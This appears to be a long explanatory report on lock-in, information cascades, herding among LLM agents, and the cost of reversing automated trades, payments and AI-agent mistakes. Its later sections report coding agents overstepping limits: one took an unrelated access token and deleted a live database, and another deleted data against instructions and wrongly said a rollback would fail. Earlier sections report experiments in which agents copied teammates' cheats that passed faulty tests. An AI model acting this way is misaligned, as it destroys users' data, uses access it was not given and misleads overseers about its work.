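A choice has increasing returns if it becomes more valuable as more people make it. The overview *Path Dependence* gives the example of a railway gauge, which benefits a railway more when more of its connecting lines use it. Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) modelled competition between two technologies with increasing returns. Economists usually cite a later version, Arthur's 1989 article *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*.

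Firms arrive one at a time in random order. Each chooses technology A or B and keeps it permanently. Half the firms are R-types, which prefer A if neither technology has users, and half are S-types, which prefer B. Suppose A and B are ordering systems for purchasing agents, and each existing user makes a system worth $20 more to the next firm that joins.

| Type of firm | Value of system A | Value of system B |
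|---|---|---|
| R-type | $150 + $20 × users of A | $100 + $20 × users of B |
| S-type | $100 + $20 × users of A | $150 + $20 × users of B |

At first, R-types choose A and S-types choose B, so A's lead over B goes up or down by one with each arrival, like a running score of coin tosses. An S-type gives up its preference when

lead of A > (b − a)/s

where b and a are what B and A are worth to it without any users, and s is the value that each user adds. Here that is 50/20, or 2.5, so a lead of three is enough. From then on both types choose A, and the lead can only grow. B has the same barrier on its side. On average one of the systems reaches its barrier after nine firms, and whichever system the first firm chose wins two times in three. If the last few firms had arrived in a different order, the other system might have won.

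To stop this by paying firms to choose B, someone would have to pay each firm slightly more than the amount by which it would otherwise prefer A.

| Lead of A | Payment to the next S-type | Payment to the next R-type |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $10 | $110 |
| 10 | $150 | $250 |
| 50 | $950 | $1,050 |
| 100 | $1,950 | $2,050 |

Each firm that joins A's lead adds $20 to the price of getting the next firm to choose the other system. A subsidy of $500 per firm would work at a lead of ten but not at a lead of fifty. The total grows faster still, because a larger lead also means that more firms have to be paid. Paying new arrivals until the systems are level would cost about $101,000 from a lead of 100 and about $402,000 from a lead of 200, so doubling the lead roughly quadruples the total.

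These numbers are based on every new user adding as much value as the last. If a system stopped improving after fifty users, the payment for an S-type could never exceed $950, however many firms joined. Arthur notes that when returns level off like this, both technologies may survive. Some technologies get worse with use. Hydroelectric power becomes more expensive as the good dam sites run out, which pushes later users towards the alternatives and limits its market share.

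Arthur's model covers the cost of getting new arrivals to choose differently, but not the cost of moving firms that have already chosen. These firms can be in lock-in, where none gains by switching alone, even if all would gain by switching together. Suppose a hundred firms use A, nobody uses B, and an improvement then makes B worth $300 more to everyone. An R-type would get about $2,150 by staying with A, $400 by moving alone, and about $2,400 if all hundred moved. S-types face much the same choice. A single company that owned all hundred agents could order them to move, and would if moving cost less than the gain, but a hundred separate owners would first have to agree.

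With increasing returns, the hundredth follower adds another $20 to the price of leaving, whereas in an information cascade that follower adds no evidence, so the group is as easy to persuade as it was after two. The two can also work together. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that copying may determine which option prevails even when people also gain from making the same choice. In the ordering example, three firms that copy one mistaken choice are enough to take the market past the barrier, and the firms then have a good reason to stay even if somebody publishes the evidence that would have ended the cascade.

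### The typewriter keyboard

The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. According to Arthur, the inventor Christopher Sholes found in 1873 that his typewriter's keys jammed when he arranged them alphabetically, so he rearranged them to make the typing bars come up from different directions. The Remington factory made about a thousand machines with this layout. Employers bought them and typists learned to use them, so other manufacturers copied the layout.

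David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, argued that typists still used an inferior keyboard because of this early start. August Dvorak had invented a supposedly much faster layout in the 1930s, and David repeated a claim that typists who switched to it recovered the cost of retraining within ten days of starting. Yet few people learned it because Dvorak machines were hard to find, and the machines were hard to find because few people had learned it. David attributed the outcome to three conditions: keyboards and typists' skills had to match, training became cheaper as more people used the same layout, and typists could not easily undo what they had learned.

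The evidence that Dvorak's keyboard is faster is weak. Arthur repeats a report that it was 35% faster, and the Library of Congress (2023) describes a US Navy test in which production reportedly rose by about 74%. That test was hardly independent, because Dvorak was then a Navy commander whose job was to find ways to speed up the Navy's work. When the federal government tried the keyboard in 1956, it decided within months to keep QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reviewed the typing experiments and found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is inferior. The original story remains popular, though, and *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a guide to the mathematics, presents both QWERTY and the VHS video format as inferior technologies that won.

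Liebowitz and Margolis seem to have the stronger case about typing speed. But typists' continued use of QWERTY doesn't show which keyboard is better, because people would stay with either one once everybody had learned it. QWERTY can therefore still serve as an example of how hard it is to leave a shared standard, but not as proof that markets choose badly.

### When is lock-in worth correcting?

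Economists use the term "path dependence" when earlier events, including accidental ones, affect which outcomes are possible or likely later. Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) observes that the past's influence on the future is hard to dispute. The claim that people get stuck with choices that no longer suit them is controversial. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, divide path dependence into three degrees.

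| Degree | What has happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First | Leaving would be costly, but the choice is as good as any other | Clock hands turn clockwise |
| Second | The choice proves inferior, but nobody could have known | Seals pass every available test and crack two years later |
| Third | People could have known and could have arranged something better | One agent has a failed test on file and the others never see it |

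(Arthur mentions that the hands of the 1433 clock in Florence cathedral turned anticlockwise. By about 1550 that convention had died out, and nobody seems to have suffered.)

Only the third degree is a failure that someone could have remedied. Information cascades are often third-degree failures, because the group already has the evidence it needs but its members don't share it. Sharing is usually easier for software agents than for people, since a company can have them all post test results in one place. More of their shared mistakes should therefore be avoidable if someone sets this up in time.

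Liebowitz and Margolis set a demanding standard for the third degree. They count the cost of organising a switch among its costs, so if getting every owner to agree would cost more than the switch would gain, they regard staying put as efficient. This is the correct comparison for someone deciding what to do now, because sunk costs are irrelevant to that decision. But used carelessly, this reasoning could make almost any lasting arrangement look efficient, since its survival suggests that changing it was too expensive.

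They avoid this problem by also counting cases in which a worthwhile correction was possible in the past, even if none remains. In a commitment cascade, the chance to make a worthwhile correction can disappear within days. Withdrawing a bad order might save $5,000 on Monday but cost more than it saves by Friday. Failing to check the order on Monday would still have been a mistake, even though leaving it alone on Friday would be sensible.

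Similar reasoning applies to laws and organisations. The political scientist Paul Pierson argued in 2000 that politics is especially prone to increasing returns, because people adapt to a rule and then defend it. Competition also corrects mistakes less effectively in politics than in markets, and politicians sometimes make rules hard to change on purpose. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, argues that shared experience lets people form matching expectations and coordinate without anyone in charge. If every haulier expects bookings by noon, a firm that books at two gets no truck, even if no haulier remembers why noon was chosen.

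### Do AI agents follow the crowd?

Experiments suggest that language models often copy each other more than people do. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapted the Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose songs by unknown bands. Each AI agent saw 48 song titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. In some groups, agents could also see how many earlier agents had recommended each song. In others, they saw these counts and the list was sorted by them. For each of 13 models, the researchers ran eight separate groups of 720 agents in each of these two conditions, and one group of 1,440 agents that saw no counts.

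Seeing the counts shifted the agents' recommendations away from those of the group that chose independently. On a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, the average shift was about nine times the human shift when agents saw the counts, and four times when the list was also sorted. Parallel groups with the same model and songs ended up with different favourites. With sorted lists, the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted a song's later popularity better than its independent appeal did, for all 13 models.

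People in the original experiment gradually corrected early accidents. In 15 of 16 groups, later choices matched the songs' independent appeal more closely than earlier ones did. The AI groups showed no consistent trend, and with sorted lists the average change was close to zero. This may be partly because agents rarely chose to read unpopular songs, so good ones had little chance to recover. When agents could read twelve songs instead of four, they copied less.

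The comparison with people is rough, because people listened to music while the agents read lyrics. With sorted lists, GPT-5 moved about as far from independent judgment as people did, while Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, moved more than eight times as far. Models that scored higher on a general index of ability were less affected, so newer models may copy less on simple tasks like this one. The agents gained nothing by agreeing with the crowd, so increasing returns can't explain why the early favourites lasted.

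Vaid studied cheating, a choice that agents knew was wrong. Cheating spread through networks of 256 agents in one of 17 experiments, which together covered 20,111 agents and six commercial models. Vaid preregistered all 17, fixing the design and predictions before collecting the data. In the 256-agent networks, the difference in cheating between agents with a cheating neighbour and the rest may overstate the effect of copying, because a programming problem that tempts one agent to cheat may also tempt its neighbours. Other experiments avoid this difficulty by controlling what each agent sees. In one, Vaid varied the number of teammates' cheats that the record listed as accepted.

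| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The first accepted cheat accounts for most of the increase, and two more add little. An information cascade would produce roughly this pattern, since early choices have nearly all the influence. But the agents may not have been ignoring their own evidence, because a teammate's cheat also showed them code that passed the faulty test. The word "accepted" may also have served as permission, and agents often gave it as their reason for copying.

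Warnings worked much better before a cheat had been accepted. When an honest agent warned the team in its chat about a cheat with no label, 20% of agents cheated. When the record listed the same cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite the same warning. A second warning helped in teams without labels, where one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat with no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record still cheated.

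These results don't show that the agents were committed to cheating. Each worked in a private copy of the task, and cheating in one round did not make honesty harder in the next. When the agents in the large networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rules. Cheating did persist within a single conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. Among fresh agents that took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. Starting a new conversation takes almost no effort, and in these experiments it removed most of the effect.

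A shared store of past work can make copying harder to undo. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a platform that automatically saved every accepted proof in a common library, where agents looking for good techniques found fraudulent ones. Starting a new conversation would not stop the copying, because the next agent would read the same library. Not every shared behaviour spreads by copying, however. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* suggests that agents in another incident may have adopted others' tricks partly because they were already looking for ways to cheat.

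Companies may be able to test for cascades before deploying a group of agents. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) measured how likely a single agent was to share a post, depending on how many of the accounts it followed had already done so. Those measurements were enough to predict whether a post would spread through a whole simulated network, and how many initial sharers it needed to do so. The method worked only when it included the number of accounts an agent followed. An agent may react differently to three sharers out of six than to fifty out of a hundred, though both are half.

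Conventions among agents are closer to Arthur's model, because an agent works more easily with partners that use the same name or message format. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli found in 2025 that groups of language models develop shared conventions without being told to, and that a committed minority can move the whole group to a new one. A company could use this to correct a bad convention by instructing some of its agents to keep using a better one. It would have to accept those agents' failed exchanges until the others changed, and rivals or attackers could use the same method to replace a good convention.

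### Agreement between copies of one model

A hundred agents may choose the same supplier without seeing each other's orders, because they run on the same model and misread the same datasheet. This looks like an information cascade, but the group has less independent evidence to recover by pooling what its members know. If each agent's test is right two times in three, but all the tests make the same errors, a vote among the agents is wrong one time in three, just like a single agent. Real groups presumably fall between this case and full independence, depending on how much their models, instructions and data overlap.

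*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports on agents that assessed applications one after another. Small models agreed with each other about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors. Models with at least 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected fewer than 0.1% of errors. The paper treats this as a cascade that gets worse with model size, because larger models write more convincing reasons that later agents accept.

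That appears to conflict with what Hashemi and colleagues found, since more capable models copied less in their experiment. But the tasks were very different, and a model with more parameters isn't necessarily more capable. The large models might also have agreed almost as often without seeing each other's answers. Hashemi and colleagues could separate copying from shared preferences because they had a group that chose independently. Without such a group, either could explain a high rate of agreement.

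A company can run the same check by giving some of its agents the task without showing them what the others chose. If their answers vary, the agents were copying one another, and hiding earlier choices should help. If they still make the same mistake, the company needs a different model, a different source of data or a person who can measure a seal.

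## What has it cost to unwind automated trades and payments?

The dollar figures in the growth model were invented, but real ones are available from stock markets, where automated programs have traded for decades and regulators investigate the worst mistakes in detail. In one of the best-documented cases, an order-routing program at the US broker Knight Capital built up about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The program contained no language model, so it was an agent only in the wider sense, but it traded faster than its owners could work out what it was doing.

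### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its SMARS program took in customers' orders, known as parent orders, and sent each to the exchanges as one or more child orders. The fullest account of what went wrong is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets.

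The trouble began with an old SMARS function called Power Peg, which counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped sending child orders once the parent order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to another part of the program, and nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked without it.

In July 2012 Knight installed new code to let its customers join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the yes-or-no setting, or flag, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight SMARS servers, and Knight did not require a second person to check. The flag now started the new function on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

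From about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server started sending child orders and kept sending them, because it received no signal that the parent orders were already filled. SMARS turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 other companies and would have to buy them later.

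The New York Stock Exchange contacted Knight within minutes of the opening, according to Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, in *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown*. Senior staff at Knight watched the positions build up in an account with a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could stop an order. The monitoring screen didn't show the limit, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Since the account held positions from several sources, staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones were coming from.

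Knight tried to repair the system while it was still trading. In one attempt, it removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. This common remedy for a bad update made things worse, because incoming orders still carried the flag, which now started Power Peg on those servers. Knight had rolled back its servers but not the orders, which left the two inconsistent, as in the checkpoint problem that Elnozahy and colleagues describe. Trading volume on the exchange peaked at 9:58, at about six times the recent average. That would fit a repair that backfired, although the SEC doesn't say when Knight removed the code.

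Knight also had no instructions telling its technicians when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

### Where the $461 million went

In its results for the quarter, Knight Capital reported trading losses of $457.6 million and related professional fees of $3.5 million. It didn't say how much of the trading loss came from the error, the delay and selling the positions, but the other evidence allows a rough breakdown.

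The error alone probably cost very little. The average loss was about $10 million a minute, as Popper (2012), in *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million*, pointed out. At that rate, stopping after five minutes would have limited the loss to $50 million. The true figure might have been lower still, because the flood took time to build. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues report that volume across the exchange was only 12% above the recent average in the first minute and 116% above it by the third. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from the delay. (This didn't take the compounding of the growth model. One faulty program and one bad repair were enough.)

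The delay was expensive because Knight bought so heavily that it pushed prices up. It could resell its $3.5 billion of unwanted shares, so it didn't lose their full value, but Popper's report suggests that it lost the money when it sold the overvalued shares back. The SEC found that in 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading. The trading loss was about 7% of the total position.

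A loss of this kind grows faster than the position. Suppose each share bought raises the price by a tiny fixed amount k, and the buyer later sells everything at the original price. The loss on Q shares is then

k·Q²/2

so buying twice as many shares loses four times as much. Prices in real markets usually react less steeply to large orders, but the loss still more than doubles. Each extra minute gave Knight more shares to get rid of and a worse price on the newest ones.

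Selling in a hurry added to the cost. Albinus's *Knight Capital's Surprise $7 Billion Bounty* cites press reports that Knight cut its position from nearly $7 billion to $4.6 billion by the end of the day. Brokers must hold capital against the shares they own, and Knight didn't have enough to open the next morning with a position that large. Goldman Sachs, a much bigger firm, agreed to buy the shares at a discount. A broker with more capital could have sold them over several weeks and would probably have lost less reversing the same mistaken trades.

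To survive the trading loss, Knight raised $400 million from a group of investors, who received 73% of the company at $1.50 a share. It also wrote down $143 million of goodwill and other intangible assets, mostly in a division that had not made the mistaken trades. Adding these figures to the trading loss would count some of the harm twice, because the loss was the reason Knight sold its shares so cheaply. Knight merged with a rival in 2013. That year it also paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first case under the rule requiring brokers to control their access to markets.

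Knight said the trades had hurt none of its customers. But the SEC found that some other people trading that morning got worse prices than they otherwise would have, while others got better ones.

### Why most of the trades stood

Knight would have lost far less if the exchanges had cancelled the trades. They could cancel "clearly erroneous" trades, which they identified mainly by price. To qualify, a trade had to be at least 30% above or below the day's opening price. The New York Stock Exchange found irregular trading in 148 stocks and cancelled trades in six, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Glitch prompts NYSE to cancel some trades in six firms’ shares* (2012).

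Fixed thresholds for cancelling trades were a response to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Exchanges then cancelled trades at prices 60% or more away from those before the fall. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, told a congressional committee that the way they had chosen this cutoff was neither clear nor transparent. Financial Planning's *Schapiro* lists the thresholds that followed for stocks halted after a sharp price move.

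| Price of the share | Distance from the trigger price at which exchanges cancel |
|---|---|
| $25 or less | 10% |
| Over $25, up to $50 | 5% |
| Over $50 | 3% |

Errors that affected twenty or more stocks had a separate threshold, a price move of 30%. A mistake in one expensive share could therefore be easier to reverse than the same mistake in 154 stocks. Knight had moved many prices a long way, but most by less than 30%.

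Knight asked the SEC for an exemption and didn't get one. Its chief executive, Thomas Joyce, said the trading was an error "by any definition" and that he would have liked more flexibility, according to the Lincoln Daily News (2012). Schapiro later said there was "not a good reason to socialize the losses" from Knight's technology across the market.

Cancelling the trades would have moved the loss to other people. Suppose a dealer sold Knight 1,000 shares at $11, when the normal price was $10, and bought 1,000 from somebody else at $10.80 to replace them. If the sale to Knight stands, the dealer makes $200. If the exchange cancels it, the dealer is left with 1,000 extra shares that cost $10.80 each and are worth $10, a loss of $800. The dealer did nothing wrong and could not have known that Knight's order was a mistake.

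Joyce had a point too. Some of the people on the other side had sold high and bought back low, and losing that windfall would have done them little harm. But with 4 million trades, the exchanges could hardly find out who had relied on each one. A price threshold is a crude substitute for finding out. The further a price is from normal, the harder it is for the other side to claim it thought the trade was genuine.

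Since then, US stock markets have relied less on cancelling trades and more on preventing trades at extreme prices. Price bands introduced in 2013 stop most shares from trading too far from their recent price. Under a rule change published in the Federal Register (2022), trades inside the bands stand except in a few cases, such as certain system failures. A broker that repeated Knight's mistake today at prices inside the bands would be even less likely to get its trades cancelled.

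### Goldman's options

A year after helping to rescue Knight, Goldman Sachs made a similar mistake. On 20 August 2013, new software turned tentative orders for stock options into live ones and priced them all at $1. (An option gives its holder the right to buy or sell shares, usually 100, at a fixed price.) The SEC (2015) found that Goldman sent out about 16,000 of these orders and that an employee lifted several automatic blocks that would have held orders back. Other firms bought the underpriced options within minutes of the market opening.

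| | Knight, 2012 | Goldman, 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| What traded | 397 million shares | 1.5 million contracts, covering 150 million shares |
| Prices | Less than 30% from the opening price in most stocks | $1 per option, often far from its value |
| What the exchanges did | Cancelled some trades in six stocks | Cancelled or repriced many trades |
| Trading loss | $457.6 million | $38 million |
| SEC penalty | $12 million | $7 million |

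Goldman could have lost $500 million without the cancellations and price changes, according to The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015). The difference of about $462 million came from the firms on the other side. Much of it was presumably profit they had expected from buying options for far less than they were worth. But some had already made other trades based on those options. A firm that buys an option to purchase shares will often sell some of those shares short to protect itself if their price falls. If an exchange then cancels the option, the firm still has the short sale, which loses money if the price rises.

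These firms also had to wait to learn what they owned. Carrier Management (2013) reported that customers of the two New York Stock Exchange options markets had until 9:30 the next morning to appeal, and that one of the markets warned that the clearing house's records might not show cancelled positions as cancelled for some time.

Exchanges can reduce the harm by changing a trade's price instead of cancelling it. The buyer loses the bargain but keeps the option, so trades that depend on it still make sense. Practice varied by exchange in 2013. About 80% of the mistaken contracts on the two New York Stock Exchange markets were cancelled, while the International Securities Exchange repriced most of the trades it reviewed, according to sources quoted in LaCapra and Frankel's *Goldman losses from options glitch in tens of millions*.

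In 2015 the options exchanges agreed on common rules for mistaken trades. According to a filing by the International Securities Exchange, published by the SEC (2015), the general policy is to reprice these trades rather than cancel them, because traders hedge. The new price differs from the fair one by a set amount, in favour of the firm that didn't make the mistake. For trades of more than 1,000 contracts, that amount triples. If it were 15 cents a share, a firm that mistakenly sold 50 contracts would give up $750, and one that sold 2,000 would give up $90,000 instead of $30,000. The exchange says the amount is larger for these trades because the other side has committed more capital and runs a bigger risk on its hedges, and because making large mistakes more expensive encourages firms to prevent them.

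The filing also addresses a way to abuse reversal. A trader could knowingly accept a suspicious price, wait, and report the trade as an error to get the money back only if the market moved the wrong way. The rules therefore define a mistaken sale as one at too low a price and a mistaken purchase as one at too high a price, so a trader who got a favorable price can't use the error to get out of the trade.

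Themis Trading's *Ripple! Goldman Algo vs. Knight Algo* (2013) suggests that Goldman got help and Knight didn't because exchanges were kinder to customers in options, where they made more of their money. It offers no direct evidence, and the prices provide a simpler explanation. Knight's trades did Knight more damage than Goldman's did Goldman, but they looked more like ordinary trades. A valuable option on sale for $1 is obviously a mistake, whereas a share that has risen 12% on heavy trading might have risen for a good reason.

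The same obstacle can arise wherever an agent deals with outsiders. Someone who has relied on a transaction stands to lose if it is reversed, and can often invoke a rule or contract against the reversal. The pump company's seal supplier has no reason to object to a cancellation five minutes after the order, but it does have a reason once it has cut the rubber or turned away another customer.

### When is a payment final?

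In August 2020 Citibank meant to send a small interest payment to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but staff used the wrong settings in its payment software and sent nearly $900 million of the bank's own money. Some lenders kept about $500 million, since Revlon did owe it to them. A New York court ruled in 2021 that they could, under a doctrine that protects creditors who don't know that a debt was paid to them by mistake. After two years of litigation, an appeals court overturned that ruling in 2022, partly because the loan wasn't due until three years after the payment.

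Payment systems try to avoid such disputes with rules that make payments final. A recipient that knows the money is safe can ship goods or pay its suppliers. If a bank could take the money back, the recipient might fail to make its next payment, and so might the firm after that, as in rollback propagation. Some European countries once had "zero-hour" rules, which cancelled all of a bankrupt firm's payments since midnight. In 1998 the European Union stopped these rules from undoing payments in its main settlement systems, because they could have made other banks fail.

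Payments become harder to recover as they get faster and depend on fewer intermediaries. In *Authorizing AI Agents on Payment Rails That Don't Forgive*, the payments blogger fintechpov ranks card payments as the most reversible, followed by bank wires, with instant and blockchain payments last.

| Payment | How the payer can get the money back | When this becomes difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Card | The payer's bank takes it back from the merchant, who can contest this | Often after about 120 days |
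| US batch transfer (ACH) | The sender reverses a duplicate or a wrong amount | After five banking days |
| Bank wire | The sender's bank asks for it back, and the recipient usually has to agree | Once the receiving bank accepts it |
| Instant transfer | The same | Within seconds |
| Blockchain | The recipient sends it back | Once the network confirms it |

A customer who disputes a payment can shift the loss to someone else even when the payment is final. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most people whom fraudsters trick into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost. The transfer itself stands, and the banks owe this compensation whether or not anyone recovers the money from the fraudster. The rule doesn't cover customers who pay the wrong amount or have a dispute with a seller.

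Blockchain payments leave more room for mistakes that no bank can catch. In an example from fintechpov, an agent sends digital dollars to the right address but on the wrong blockchain. The amount is normal, the address is on the approved list, and a trial run succeeds because the payment will go through, but the recipient can't reach the money on that blockchain.

### Changing the whole ledger

In 2016 users of the Ethereum blockchain reversed a theft by changing its ledger. The thief had stolen from The DAO, an investment fund that existed as a program on Ethereum and had raised about $150 million in ether, Ethereum's currency. When an investor withdrew money, the program paid out before it updated the investor's balance. On 17 June an attacker exploited this flaw with a program that repeatedly requested another payment before the update, and took about 3.6 million ether, then worth more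 than $50 million.

No one could switch The DAO off, but its rules held the stolen ether in a separate account for several weeks before the attacker could spend it. Developers first proposed that the computers running Ethereum refuse to process transactions involving the ether. They dropped this plan when researchers found that attackers could exploit the change to overload the network. Instead, on 20 July, most of the network switched to a new version of the software with different rules, known as a "hard fork", which moved the ether into a program from which investors could claim refunds.

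The fork changed only the balances connected with The DAO, so nobody had to redo a month of other transactions. This was possible only because the attacker couldn't yet spend the ether. If the attacker had sold it to thousands of buyers, the developers would have had to take it from people who had paid for it, or create new ether at every other holder's expense.

Opponents argued that the point of a blockchain is that nobody can rewrite it, and that under The DAO's own terms its code was final. They warned that if developers stepped in for a fund in which many prominent users had invested, governments and other victims would ask for similar interventions. They also doubted that the community had agreed to this one. In an informal vote, more than 80% of the ether counted was in favour, but the count covered only about 5% of all ether.

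Some of them refused to switch and kept the old ledger running under the name Ethereum Classic, where the theft was never reversed. Anyone who had owned ether before the fork now had coins on both ledgers. At first, a payment on one could also be valid on the other, so people who meant to spend one kind of coin sometimes lost both. The fork got investors their money back but permanently split the network. Ethereum has not used a fork to reverse later losses. In November 2017 a user accidentally disabled a program that many digital wallets depended on, which froze more than 500,000 ether, and a proposal to release the money by changing the rules failed.

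### When an AI agent buys the wrong thing

Most of the rules that apply when an AI agent makes a bad purchase predate such agents. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every US state except New York has adopted, lets programs form binding contracts even if no person reviews them. It also lets an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with another party's program cancel the resulting transaction if the program offered no chance to correct the mistake. The individual must report the mistake promptly and must not have benefited from the goods. This rule helps a person who mistypes an order on a website, but it is not clear that it helps a person whose own agent makes the mistake.

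Rules on unauthorised payments have a similar gap. US law generally limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card charges to $50. For debit cards and bank transfers, a payment usually counts as authorised if the customer gave the means of payment to whoever made it. The law is unsettled on whether this includes giving them to software, but a customer who gave an agent card details and told it to shop will struggle to argue that the purchase was unauthorised. A complaint about the goods won't help either if the supplier delivered what the agent ordered.

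Payment companies have worked mainly on providing evidence about transactions. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, has users sign a digital record of what they asked for and, when they are present, of the final basket and price. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, from October 2025, helps merchants tell approved shopping agents from other bots. Google's signed records can show that a customer asked for 45 mm seals and the agent ordered 40 mm ones, but they don't by themselves determine whether the customer, the agent's developer or the merchant should pay for the difference.

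Legislators have done a little more. A California law in force since January 2026 stops companies that develop or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI acted autonomously. The European Commission withdrew its proposal for a directive on AI liability in 2025. The EU's revised product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product, but they cover only injury, damaged property and lost data, not wasted payments.

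Fintechpov objects to setting money aside for agents' mistakes as companies do for card fraud. It argues that fraud losses are predictable because they come from many unrelated events, whereas an agent that gets one address wrong may send every later payment there too. An agent that pays a few cents at a time for useless data may never exceed a spending limit, and disputing any one payment would cost more than the payment.

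European consumers can return most goods bought online within 14 days, regardless of whose fault the mistake was, and since June 2026 sellers have had to provide a button for withdrawing from the contract. A household whose agent orders the wrong washing machine seal can send it back, though it may have to pay the postage. The pump company doesn't have this right because it is a business, so whether it can return its 200 seals depends on the supplier's terms.

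## What can be repaired after lost data, physical harm or a false public statement?

A refund can fully correct a mistaken payment, because any €6,000 is as good as the €6,000 that left the account. Other losses have no equivalent substitute. If an agent deletes the pump company's customer list, only a copy of that list can restore it. If a machine breaks a worker's wrist, money can pay the hospital bill but can't undo the injury. If an agent publishes a false claim about a supplier, the company can take the page down, but people who have read it will still remember it.

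### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. The agent's login details didn't match, so it searched for others and found an access token in an unrelated file. It used the token to delete the storage volume that held the live database at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. The deletion took nine seconds, according to the company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

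When Crane asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know it also allowed deletions.

The backups seemed to have gone too. Crane blamed Railway for storing them in the same volume as the data, and pointed to a warning in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes all backups. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent used an older programming interface that deleted volumes at once. The same command also applied to the backups, which then looked unavailable on the dashboard. Railway also kept "disaster backups" at another site in case a data centre failed, and these survived.

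Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data, so he restored his newest backup, which was three months old. On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The newest firms had disappeared from the database, but the payment processor Stripe was still billing them. He expected fixing that mismatch to take weeks.

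Railway's chief executive spoke to Crane on Sunday and restored the data within 30 minutes (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). The recovery was apparently complete, according to *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

Detection took minutes and the repair took half an hour. Most of the harm came from the two days in between, when nobody at PocketOS knew that a good copy existed. Restoring the data could not undo Saturday's disruption at the rental firms or bring the database up to date, because the recovered copy presumably ended on Friday afternoon. The weekend's bookings were in the stopgap system, and somebody would have had to merge the two. Copying the old data over the new would have erased the weekend's work, just as the later writer's work was erased in Waghmare and Sufi's tests.

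Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer lost a volume in the same way and asked for help on the company's forum, in the thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026). A Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent. But Abdelwahab writes that Railway keeps disaster backups even for customers who haven't set up their own, so that customer's data may have been recoverable too. Whether a deletion is treated as irreversible can therefore depend on which employee answers the support request.

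Agents can also be wrong about what is recoverable. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's coding agent, which he had told to change nothing without permission. The agent deleted the live database, which held records of about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It then told Lemkin that a rollback would not restore the data, but he tried one and recovered it.

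These two cases ended well partly because a hosting company had kept copies. Crane mentions another Cursor user who asked for help finding duplicate articles and watched the agent delete a dissertation, the operating system and personal files. Files on a laptop have no backup at another site unless the owner has arranged one.

### Deleted data that survives and leaked data that spreads

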